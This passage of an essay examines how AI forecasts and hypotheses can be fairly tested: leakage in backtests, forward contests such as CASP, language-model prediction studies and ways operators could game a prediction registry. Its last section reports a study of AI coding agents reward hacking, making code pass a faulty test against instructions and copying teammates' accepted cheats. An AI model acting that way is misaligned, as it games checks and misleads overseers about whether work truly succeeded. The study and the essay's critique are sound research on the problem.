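### Predictions that nobody tests

Some predictions will never get a result. A hospital might close, an experiment might fail for technical reasons, or too few patients might develop dementia. *Foresight Arena* leaves unresolved questions out of its scores, and Sargsyan's software records a crashed run as "no result" and continues. This is reasonable if the missing result has nothing to do with whether the prediction was right. But an operator who runs the tests can abandon the ones that are going badly.

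Suppose an operator registers 100 predictions, tests 40 and gets 24 successes. The success rate is 60% of those tested but only 24% of those registered. If all the untested predictions would have succeeded, the true rate would be 84%. A registry should publish both the 60% and the 24%, along with why each remaining prediction went untested. A large gap between the two rates means the record depends heavily on the missing tests.

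The fairest default is to count a prediction as a failure if its operator was responsible for the test and missed the deadline. It should count as untested only if the registration allows for the reason, such as a group having fewer than the minimum of 500 diagnoses, or if an independent body confirms that the test was impossible. Either way, it should stay in the registered total. With Benjamini and Hochberg's method, the registry can keep it there by giving it a p-value of 1, so that abandoning a test never makes it easier for the operator's other findings to pass.

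## What happens when AI predictions meet results that did not yet exist?

Researchers often test AI forecasting systems on questions with known answers, because they can finish in an afternoon instead of waiting years for new results. But those answers, or clues to them, may be in a model's training data or in the sources it can search. This problem, called leakage, can make a system look much better than it is, so a good score means little if the system could have looked up the answers. Testing a system on results that don't yet exist rules leakage out, and using results that nobody has published makes it unlikely. AI systems have done well in some of these tests and poorly in others.

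### How answers leak into a test

Leakage was widespread in research that used machine learning before anyone asked language models to forecast. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed the literature and found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts include only papers in which somebody found the problem, so they don't measure how common leakage is overall.

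Some of the errors are simple, such as testing a program on the data that trained it. Others are harder to notice. For example, if hospital records include prescriptions for dementia drugs, a program that predicts dementia from those records could score very well just by picking out patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. Kapoor and Narayanan found several kinds of leakage in four prominent papers on predicting civil wars, all of which claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

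A forward prediction prevents both kinds of error in the dementia example, because next year's diagnoses and prescriptions don't exist when the program makes its prediction. But researchers can still test the program on people unlike those the claim is about, which is another fault on the Princeton list.

Language models make leakage harder to avoid, because their training data may describe the outcome of almost any past event. Researchers who want quick results often run a backtest, in which they ask a model to forecast events as if it were some earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a backtest can give away answers the model has never seen. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. A model that knows the backtest is being run in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a "yes"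 could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 10% of the questions in one published data set were easy for this reason.

Questions written from old news reports have a similar flaw, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Few people would have thought to ask this unless a body had been found there.

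Researchers usually try to avoid leakage by using only events after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data officially end. Paleka and colleagues warn that companies publish this date to guide users but don't guarantee it. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for its model GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since press reports in October had discussed a possible visit. A model's release date is a safer limit, because the model's training must have finished by then.

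The release date doesn't help if the model can search the web. Many researchers use a search engine's date filter to hide later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, by searching for pages from before each of 393 questions opened on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. One page was a 2016 article about North Korea whose sidebar mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Another was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

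El Lahib and colleagues gave an open model from OpenAI different sets of pages from a search for 93 forecasting questions. With no pages, the model had a Brier score of 0.244, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Pages without later information left the score almost unchanged, at 0.242. Pages with strong clues or the answer itself improved it to 0.108, which looks like considerable skill. This was close to a worst case, because the team chose questions for which the search had returned at least one page with the answer.

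Even a partial memory of the outcome can distort a model's score. Suppose a model would give an event a 60% chance, but a half-remembered news story moves its forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%. If the event happened, the model's Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.04, which is three-quarters of the improvement it would get from knowing the answer. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this fraction is the same for any starting probability, as long as the memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth.

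Zhang and Stadie also show that the usual check for leakage doesn't work. Researchers compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, and suspect leakage if it did better on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions. A model's knowledge is best for the period just before its cutoff and gradually goes out of date, so its scores can fall over time without leakage.

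Backtests can still be useful with a better check for leakage. A model's general knowledge should fade gradually after its training cutoff, while memorised answers stop abruptly, so a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff suggests leakage. Researchers can also compare the model with one whose training ended before any of the events. Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to leading models and found one case that looked like leakage. They found no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged for being more accurate before the cutoff.

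### Registering an analysis for the next model

Most forward tests are slow, but Thomas and colleagues designed one that usually takes a couple of weeks. It is for studies that use a language model to label data. The researcher uses current models to settle the analysis, then registers the prompts, the settings, the statistical test and a rule for which future models qualify. Only the result from the first qualifying model released afterwards counts. For someone registering on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait would have been about ten days.

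The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a new model qualifies. Otherwise the researcher could try several new models and find a reason to reject those that gave answers they didn't want. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the eligible families of models and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers.

The team tested the protocol on two tasks in which the effect was absent. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was AI-written. In the other, it read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. A researcher promoting a diet would want the model to pick the second day, but these people had not started a diet between the two days, and the second day was no lower on average. The team counted a false result if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written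 or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

They ran 11 configurations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies, 14 released before they registered the protocol and six afterwards. Some prompts hinted at the desired answer, for example by suggesting that people might have chosen healthier food on the second day. For each false result, they checked whether the same configuration also gave a false result on the next model. The last row of the table, calculated from their published results, shows how often any configuration gave a false result on any model.

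| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False results | 23 | 44 |
| Stopped by moving to the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Carried over to the next model | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |
| False results among all usable runs | 12% | 24% |

In the food-diary task, a configuration that had just produced a false result was only slightly more likely than others to produce one on the next model (27% against 24%). Searching for a misleading prompt on the current model therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next. The search gave some advantage in the peer-review task, where the false-result rate on the next model was 26% for configurations that had just produced a false result and 12% overall.

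The 73% is less impressive as a measure of p-hacking prevented, because many of the false results were probably due to chance. Thomas and colleagues set the threshold at 53% so that they could detect small shifts, but with 100 pairs of diaries, a model guessing at random would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of runs. A conventional significance test would require 59, which only two of the 44 false results reached. On the next model, one of those two configurations fell to 51% and the other to 53%, just enough to count as carried over.

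Most of these comparisons used models that already existed, so they were backtests of the protocol. The forward test was the team's own registered run, in which six of seven false results did not carry over to Grok 4.20. Those six were the only peer-review result and five of the six food-diary results. All seven came from GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released too recently for it to be listed in the registration. Five configurations had given false results on the previous model, GPT-5.3, and none of those carried over either. An outside registry dated the run and the team reported all 11 configurations, but the number of cases is very small.

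A dishonest researcher would choose a configuration more carefully. Thomas and colleagues tried registering the one with the largest false effect on the latest model, and the one that had worked on the most models so far. The protocol still stopped at least 60% of the false results. When they analyzed each company's models separately, it stopped at least half of them, although some companies had released only a few models.

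Just waiting for a better model would not be enough. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result with at least one configuration, and a researcher who waited without registering could try all 11 configurations on the new model and report whichever worked. The protocol helps because it allows only one attempt. It also seems to preserve real effects. When the team resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in calories, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a second run on the same model did.

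But a new model may make the same mistake as the old one. If every model underestimates the calories in restaurant meals, for example, switching models won't correct the error.

### A blind contest for protein structures

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, has used forward tests since 1994. Every two years, research teams predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules whose structures are not yet public. According to CASP (2026), laboratories tell the organisers which structures they expect to release soon. The organisers publish the sequence of building blocks in each molecule, and teams submit their predicted structures before a deadline. Independent assessors, who can't compete in the part of the contest they judge, then compare the predictions with the laboratory measurements.

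CASP meets most of the requirements for a registry of AI predictions. Teams submit every prediction by a dated deadline, and CASP publishes all of them with their scores. Assessors compare teams with one another and, where possible, also apply the previous contest's criteria to measure progress. Entrants don't choose the questions, so a team can't improve its record by finding proteins that are easy to predict. A registry of AI-generated hypotheses would lack this safeguard. But a laboratory may already have measured a structure when the predictions are due, so the test depends on the laboratory keeping it secret.

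The contest has confirmed some large advances. In 2020 many predictions for single proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, mainly because of AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind. In 2022 accuracy rose sharply for complexes of several proteins. In 2024 more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 predictions. For every target that was a single protein domain, at least one group found the right overall fold, and *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* described this problem as nearly solved.

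CASP has also shown that some researchers went too far when they said that deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind AlphaFold2, had solved the problem of predicting the structures of nucleic acids such as RNA. In the 2024 contest and a later one on the platform Kaggle, deep-learning methods were usually no better than older ones, and both kinds failed badly when nobody had measured a similar structure before. A backtest could easily have missed this, because known structures tend to resemble others in a program's training data.

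The organisers of the 2026 contest, CASP17, therefore chose harder targets, including immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to the molecule it binds. CASP called these complexes a major failure area for current methods. The results came out around the conference in Rome that opened on 30 November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins, for protein complexes overall and for immune complexes. The team's software runs several prediction programs and selects the best candidate structure.

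Mao and Yang give rankings, which show that the team beat its competitors but not how accurate its structures were. A team could rank first even if every team predicted immune complexes badly. A drug developer would need to know how far the predicted structures were from the measured ones.

### Can language models predict experiments?

Protein structure prediction works well as a contest because a measurement shows whether each prediction is correct. Predicting the result of an experiment is closer to what an AI scientist would have to do, but the evidence on how well AI does this is more mixed.

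The most encouraging study is in social science. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in 2026, used 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, which had tested, for example, whether a message changed people's opinions. Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4, now an old model, to answer as different kinds of participants would. They predicted 469 effects by comparing its simulated answers with and without each message.

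The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished experiments. Leakage would have made the predictions better for published experiments instead. In a second set of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

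However, Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. This error doesn't lower the correlation. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 points correlate perfectly with the results. They would help choose the best message but would fail as registered predictions with a narrow range. An AI scientist that overestimated the drug's effect on dementia twofold would predict 40% fewer diagnoses instead of 20%, outside the range it had to hit.

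Most of the experiments had finished before anyone asked GPT-4 to predict their results, so this was not strictly a forward test. But the model did not have access to the results of the unpublished experiments. The study also compared GPT-4 with human forecasters, a demanding baseline, and found that combining the two sets of predictions worked better than using either alone.

Predictions about natural science have been much less accurate. *SciPredict* asked 15 models 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, compared with about 20% for human experts. The questions came from papers published after 31 March 2025, a cutoff intended to prevent leakage. But some of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, came out in late 2025, so the safer rule of using only papers published after a model's release would exclude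 many of these papers. Any leakage would have raised the scores, so the models' forecasting ability may be even lower than the scores suggest.

The two studies scored predictions differently, so the gap between their results doesn't necessarily mean that people are easier to predict than chemicals. *SciPredict* required the right option, an explanation that met experts' criteria or a number within an accepted range. The social-science study gave credit for putting effects in roughly the right order. A registry could score the direction and size of an effect separately to show readers which of them an AI scientist predicts well.

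Two studies asked language models to predict the results of experiments in AI research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used ideas for improving language models that nobody had put online. Expert researchers spent an average of 103 hours testing each idea. A forecasting system then predicted which method had worked better in each of 33 pairs of a new idea and its baseline. It was right about 21 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of skill.

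The other study, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, is larger and uses much newer models. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, such as adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions. They ran each experiment and asked five models to predict the new score from the idea and the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would improve or worsen for 82% of the 269 ideas that could be analysed. Its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the results. The weakest model, Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for 13% of the variation.

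Someone using the models' forecasts to decide whether to run an experiment should expect a smaller change in the score than the model predicts. The study's figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. For the other models, it averaged about 0.6 to 0.7. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. When an idea changed the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted a change of about 1.2 on average. But that comparison starts from the result, which someone deciding whether to run an experiment doesn't yet know.

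Even a forecaster who made the best possible use of limited information would seem, in hindsight, to underestimate the largest changes, because these usually owe something to factors the forecaster couldn't foresee.

An AI scientist might be too optimistic when forecasting its own hypotheses. Bansal and colleagues tested for this by comparing each model's forecasts of its own ideas with other models' forecasts of the same ideas, and found no sign of favouritism. Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on one task and 2% on another, so a model's accuracy on one kind of experiment may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

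The models couldn't have memorised these results, because the experiments were new. But the researchers already had the results when they asked for the predictions, and they didn't register the predictions publicly. They did report failures as well as successes, and the only ideas they excluded were 19 whose runs failed or for which a model gave no usable prediction. The 82% would be easier to judge against a tougher baseline than guessing. The team had asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and half to worsen it, so one option is to assume that every idea had its intended effect.

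### Predicting which findings will replicate

SCORE, the research programme that replicated about half of a sample of papers in the social and behavioural sciences, also compared forecasts by people and machines. According to the Center for Open Science, two teams collected human forecasts of whether findings would replicate. One had small groups hold structured discussions of each claim, and the other ran prediction markets, where people bet on the outcomes. By their best-performing measures, the forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time.

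Someone who always predicted failure would have been right about half the time if the forecasts covered a similar mix of claims. The human forecasts clearly did better. The two figures are probably a little too high, because each comes from the most successful of several ways of scoring the forecasts.

Three other teams built automated methods. One created a prediction market whose traders were all bots, and the other two used algorithms to assess the credibility of each claim. None of the three methods consistently predicted which findings would replicate. The Center for Open Science says this suggests caution about earlier studies in which machine methods had seemed to work. A method can do well on old replications by learning features that happen to distinguish those studies, then fail on new ones.

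These results don't show that current AI models would fail too, because SCORE began in 2019, before modern language models, and its automated methods worked differently. But its human forecasts would be a good baseline for newer systems. An AI scientist that correctly predicted 75% of a set of replications would beat a coin toss, but groups of people working from the published papers have done about as well.

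### Protein designs and a matching hypothesis

An AI system that designs a new protein implicitly predicts how the protein will behave. In November 2026, OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by its general-purpose language model GPT-6.2. The company's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes evidence of binding for each of five targets, the molecules the proteins were meant to attach to. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. About 11% of the designs bound, according to the UA.News article *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*.

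A success rate of 11% can be useful in protein design, though it would be very poor for published findings. If each design has an 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. The real chance would vary between targets, and a protein that binds still has to pass many other tests before it can become a drug.

Leakage probably doesn't explain these successes, since the laboratory had not yet tested the new proteins when the model designed them. The percentage also counts the tested designs that failed, which a report of only the successes would leave out. It doesn't count candidates that the specialised models rejected before testing. To judge how much GPT-6.2 contributed, we would need to know how often the specialised models succeed without it on the same five targets. Beating chance is too easy a test because a random protein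 would almost never bind.

In February 2025, Google announced the AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. The system became known for a single success. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying pieces of DNA that move between bacteria, and wanted to know how one family had spread to so many species. They had found that the DNA builds its own protein shell but takes tails from different viruses that infect bacteria. Each kind of tail lets it enter different species.

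*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer crucial to bacterial evolution* (Penadés, Gottweis and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers put their question to the co-scientist before publishing their own finding. The system took two days to produce five ranked hypotheses, and the first matched that finding. The ranking matters because a match anywhere in a long list would have been much less surprising.

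But part of the answer was already public. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the co-scientist had been given a 2023 paper in which the same team showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The system still had to infer that the tails could come from viruses of different species, which is a much smaller step than discovering the whole mechanism. The researchers' years of work also included testing the idea in the laboratory.

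The researchers also knew the answer when they wrote the question, so they could have included a hint without meaning to. A single success, even a genuine one, isn't enough to estimate how often the co-scientist is right. For a better test, 50 laboratories could each submit a question before running the experiment that would answer it. The co-scientist would register its first-ranked hypothesis for every question, and experts in the same field would register theirs after reading the same papers. After the experiments, anyone could count how often the co-scientist and the experts had been right.

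## How could the requirement be gamed?

Little depended on the scores in most of these forward tests. That would change if journals published only findings that came with successful predictions, or if companies used the scores to sell their models. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* argues that hypotheses went through the same change, from a tool to a goal in themselves, and that scientists learned to HARK (hypothesize after the results are known). The article predicts that something similar will happen to preregistration badges.

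*How to Crack Pre-registration* (Yamada, 2018) explains why a researcher might game a registry instead of inventing data. Fabrication is clearly misconduct, and institutions punish it. Many ways of gaming a registry only slightly extend ordinary research habits, so they are less risky for the researcher.

### Running the test first

The simplest trick is to run a study, see the result and then register a "prediction" of it. In 2018, Yamada imagined a researcher who finishes a questionnaire study and writes it up, then registers the paper's introduction and methods, recreates the data files with later dates, and publishes the paper as preregistered. Yamada concluded that journals had no way to detect this.

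Sometimes the only sign of gaming is a record that looks too good. If an operator's tests have 80% power, 20 predictions from true hypotheses would all succeed only about 1% of the time. Replication Index's *P-Hacking Preregistered Studies Can Be Detected* applies similar reasoning to seven preregistered experiments on whether walking through a virtual doorway weakens anchoring. All seven gave significant results, but none of the p-values was below 0.005. With 80% power, about half the p-values should have been below 0.005, and the chance of all seven falling between 0.005 and 0.05 is about 1 in 4,500.

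Such a pattern doesn't show what caused it, so it isn't proof of misconduct. The experimenters had already answered a similar critique by pointing out that they had reported every registered study and repeated the effect in a larger sample. They also cited warnings that these checks raise false alarms when critics choose which papers to test.

The best defence is to test predictions against data that don't yet exist and that someone else will collect. Data from an operator's own automated laboratory are harder to police. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2021), in *Pre-registration*, recommend random audits of data, like drug tests in sport, which deter doping even if they are rare. An auditor could ask the laboratory to repeat a randomly chosen experiment while someone watches.

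Vaccaro proposes that researchers disclose their pilot testing. They could also lie in that disclosure, but the lie would stay on the record, and the raw outputs and code there might later expose it.

### Revealing only the winner

On the day of the 2014 World Cup final, a Twitter account made the match look fixed by deleting its wrong predictions. The posts that remained, dated before the game, correctly said that Germany would win 1–0 in extra time and that Mario Götze would score. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) explains that the trick is to post every possible outcome on a locked account and delete the wrong ones before unlocking it. The dates were genuine, but *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* (Lumley, 2014) points out that a dated post can't show that its author didn't also predict something else.

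Researchers could register many nearly identical experiments and report only those that succeed, which Yamada calls "overissuing." If the registrations are sealed, they could do this without running any experiments.

Suppose an operator wants a perfect record on ten yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether each of ten drugs will pass a trial. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sequences of answers. The operator writes a registration for each sequence, publishes only the digests, and waits. Whatever happens, exactly one registration will have all ten answers right, and the operator reveals that one. Another ten will have nine right, so the operator could reveal one of those instead if a perfect record would look suspicious.

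The operator was certain to have a perfect record to show, but a reader who sees only the winner would calculate that a guesser had a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so well. The 1,024 people guessing coin tosses in the earlier example had only a 63% chance of producing a perfect record, because some of them would make the same guesses. Asking for a longer record doesn't help much. Twenty yes-or-no outcomes have about a million possible sequences, and a program could write and seal a registration for each one in minutes.

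Numerical predictions are even easier to cover. In the dementia example, the operator could seal five registrations, each predicting a different range for the ratio of diagnoses (0.5 to 0.7, 0.7 to 0.9, and so on up to 1.5), and one of the predictions would almost certainly come true.

Existing registries give only partial protection against gaming. On the Open Science Framework, nobody can edit or delete a registration, and a withdrawn one leaves basic details behind, according to the site's *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s*. But researchers can keep a registration private for up to four years, during which outsiders see a "page not found" message, as *Addressing Fear of Scooping on OSF Preregistrations* explains. On AsPredicted, the site that Simmons and colleagues built, authors decide when to make a registration public.

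An independent registry would stop operators from hiding their failed predictions if it held every sealed prediction and eventually published them all. The registry would have to verify operators' identities, or one person could open 1,024 accounts. Readers should give no credit for a prediction that an operator sealed elsewhere and revealed only after it came true.

In 2021 Simmons and colleagues worried less about hidden studies than about p-hacking, because hidden studies were expensive. They thought no individual could keep running them, since a researcher with a false hypothesis would need 20 registered studies, on average, to get one success. If an experiment on AI agents costs a dollar, a researcher could run those 20 studies for $20.

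### Vague and hedged wording

A vague prediction lets its author decide afterwards what counts as success. Simmons and colleagues give the example of a study that measures "preference for the color blue". In a precise plan, participants would rate four colours on a seven-point scale, and the researcher would subtract the average rating of the other three from the rating for blue. A plan to collect "between 100 and 200 observations" is also too loose, since the researcher could stop at any point in that range.

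Readers can sometimes catch a plan that was vague or not followed by comparing it with the paper. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a blog post, describes a preregistered experiment that seemed to have worked as intended. But the comparison showed that the plan was too vague to be useful and that the paper's successful results did not follow it. Researchers also depart from plans for innocent reasons, but here the registration made the paper look more rigorous than it was.

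An AI scientist can hedge a precise prediction by including many possible outcomes. For example, it might predict that a drug will reduce at least one of ten named diseases. If each disease has a 5% chance of appearing to fall by luck, and the ten are independent, the prediction has a 40% chance of success even if the drug does nothing. A registry should count this as ten predictions.

Registering the analysis code removes most of the vagueness when the outcome is a number. When someone has to judge the outcome, the registry could test a prediction's wording before accepting it. It could invent a dozen possible results and ask two people to independently mark each as a success or a failure. If they disagreed, the operator would have to rewrite the prediction.

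### Safe predictions

An operator can also inflate its success rate with predictions that are clear and honest but test almost nothing. For example, "Fewer than half of the patients over 65 who start the drug in 2027 will have a dementia diagnosis by the end of 2030" is nearly certain to come true whether or not the drug works. Suppose the operator registers 90 predictions like this, each with a 99% chance of success, and ten predictions based on false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance. About 90 of the 100 will succeed, so the operator can advertise a 90% success rate.

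Lumley points out that none of the World Cup account's predictions was improbable, so a few correct ones meant little. If it had predicted Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semi-final, people should have paid attention.

If an operator pads its record with 90 safe predictions, comparing each prediction with a baseline exposes the padding, because outsiders would also have given those 90 a 99% chance. Someone other than the operator has to set the baseline. If the registry used the success rate of similar past predictions, for example, an operator could lower the baseline by filing a batch of absurd predictions.

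### Flooding the registry

An operator who can't hide failed predictions may still be able to register so many predictions that the failures go unnoticed. Suppose an AI scientist registers a prediction for every combination of 1,500 drugs and 200 diseases, 300,000 in all. If every hypothesis is false and each prediction has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, about 15,000 will succeed. Whenever another laboratory discovers that one of the drugs works for one of the diseases, the operator can also point to an old entry and claim to have predicted it.

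Too many registrations at once would overwhelm any registry that reviews plans before accepting them, as the parapsychology registry in Edinburgh does. Most registrations on the Open Science Framework have no outside moderator. Researchers approve their own, and the system approves a registration automatically if the researchers don't respond within 48 hours.

Flooding is easy to see in the totals, because the operator has a huge number of entries, many almost identical, and a success rate close to chance. A registry could charge a deposit and return it when the operator posts the result. At $10 an entry, the 300,000 predictions would tie up $3 million. But Yamada warns that gaming a registry already favours rich laboratories, and a large AI company could easily afford the deposit.

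An error budget like the one in alpha-investing is a better defence because money can't buy more of it. An operator who registers thousands of bad hypotheses soon faces thresholds that almost nothing can pass. Each operator needs a separate budget, or a company could sabotage its competitors by flooding the registry and using up a shared budget.

### Abandoning tests that start badly

An operator who sees early results can drop the tests that are going badly, which raises the success rate among completed tests without altering any data. Suppose an operator tests many useless drugs, and 5% of the tests would succeed by luck if all were completed. If the operator checks each test halfway through and abandons those in which the drug looks harmful so far, about half of them, almost 10% of the completed tests will succeed by luck.

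Researchers often leave out the results of hypotheses they registered. Maziarz cites a 2023 study by van den Akker and colleagues, who found that researchers had not reported all their planned hypotheses in about half of preregistered psychology experiments.

The opposite trick is to extend a test that has narrowly failed. *SPARKing* describes imaginary researchers who plan for 64 participants and get a p-value of 0.08. They redo their sample-size calculation with a different type of test, which raises the target to 82, and the larger sample gives 0.07. They then change the assumptions and calculate again.

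To prevent both tricks, a registry can fix the end date and keep early results from the operator. It can also treat an unexplained missing result as a failure, but the size of the penalty matters. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trained a language model to forecast, tried two penalties for a missing forecast: a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and a score of 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%.

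With the milder penalty, an operator who had registered a 90% chance of success would benefit from abandoning the test once early results lowered the true chance below 70%. The expected score for finishing would then be worse than the 0.25 given for abandoning. With the harsher penalty, abandoning a test never helps, because even a completely wrong prediction can't score worse than 1.

### Choosing who measures the outcome

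An operator can choose a friendly laboratory, or tell the people who judge the results which outcome it hopes for. It might also change the outcome. For example, a company that predicts rapid growth in a research topic could have its AI systems write papers on that topic.

One warning sign is a tester whose results favour an operator more than other testers' results do. A registry could look for this by sending a random tenth of each operator's predictions to a second tester.

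To guard against this, Yamada proposes that the journal, rather than the researchers, choose an outside laboratory to run the registered experiment. The journal would hide the researchers' names from the laboratory and keep a record of how precisely each laboratory works. Yamada suggests that universities or funding agencies could pay. This would be much cheaper for predictions that only require running code on existing hospital systems than for those that need a new experiment.

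Hiding the operator's name is not enough if the tester can see the prediction. The registry should give the tester the measurement procedure but withhold the predicted result.

### Choosing a favourable design

Maziarz's objection to preregistration would apply even if everyone followed a perfectly detailed plan. Its premises are that journals reward results that differ from those already published, and that many results depend on small choices of design and analysis. Before registering, researchers can therefore choose a design that is likely to give a novel result, which Maziarz calls "pre-hacking". Each study would be rigorous on its own, but the literature would be full of contradictions.

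A drug company that expects its product to work best in one group of patients can register a trial that enrols only that group. It can also choose a sugar pill as the placebo. Some older antihistamines cause a dry mouth, so patients can tell that they have received the real drug and may report feeling better as a result. A placebo that also causes a dry mouth would remove this advantage.

There is some evidence for both premises. Maziarz cites a 2011 study that found that early replications of clinical trials contradict the original results more often than they would by chance. A 2024 study combined 19 social science projects and found that differences in design changed the results about as much as differences in analysis did.

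The conflicting findings can both be true. A drug can beat a sugar pill but fail to beat a placebo with the same side effects. The mistake is to turn either result into a general claim that the drug works or doesn't. Maziarz also accepts that pre-hacking doesn't count as p-hacking under a strict definition, because nobody has misused a statistical method.

The premise about incentives applies to AI only if people reward AI systems for novelty. Agents in the society of 936 AI scientists cited negative results as often as positive ones when both earned the same credit. The premise about fragile results applies fully to AI, as Vaccaro's anchoring experiments show. AI also makes pre-hacking easier. A researcher has to guess from experience which design will give the desired result, but an AI scientist could try thousands of designs on old hospital records in an afternoon and register the one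 that worked best.

A forward prediction prevents some of this. If a design looked good only because of a fluke in the old records, it will probably fail on new ones, much as most strategically chosen prompts failed under the next-model protocol. But predictions from a design with a lasting bias will keep succeeding. Suppose one AI scientist compares the blood-pressure drug with an alternative that doctors give to frailer patients, and predicts 20% fewer dementia diagnoses. Another compares it with a drug that doctors give to equally healthy patients, and predicts no difference. Both predictions could succeed and earn good scores, and readers still wouldn't know whether the drug delays dementia.

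Maziarz points out that publishing the registered total doesn't solve this problem, because the conflicts come from the designs as well as from luck. Vaccaro makes a more useful suggestion, which is to register a set of reasonable designs and a rule for combining their results. Where that would cost too much, experts could list ten reasonable comparisons and the registry could draw one at random after the operator has filed the prediction. A claim that depends on one favourable comparison would then have only a 1 in 10 chance of being tested on it.

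### Would AI agents cheat without being asked?

An AI agent might game the check even if its operator didn't want to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how cheating starts and spreads among agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

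Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

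The cheating spread once the record contained an example. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

The effect also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. Most of the difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

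We can't use the 94% figure to estimate how often AI scientists would game a registry. It comes from one model doing programming tasks with a test that no honest agent could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

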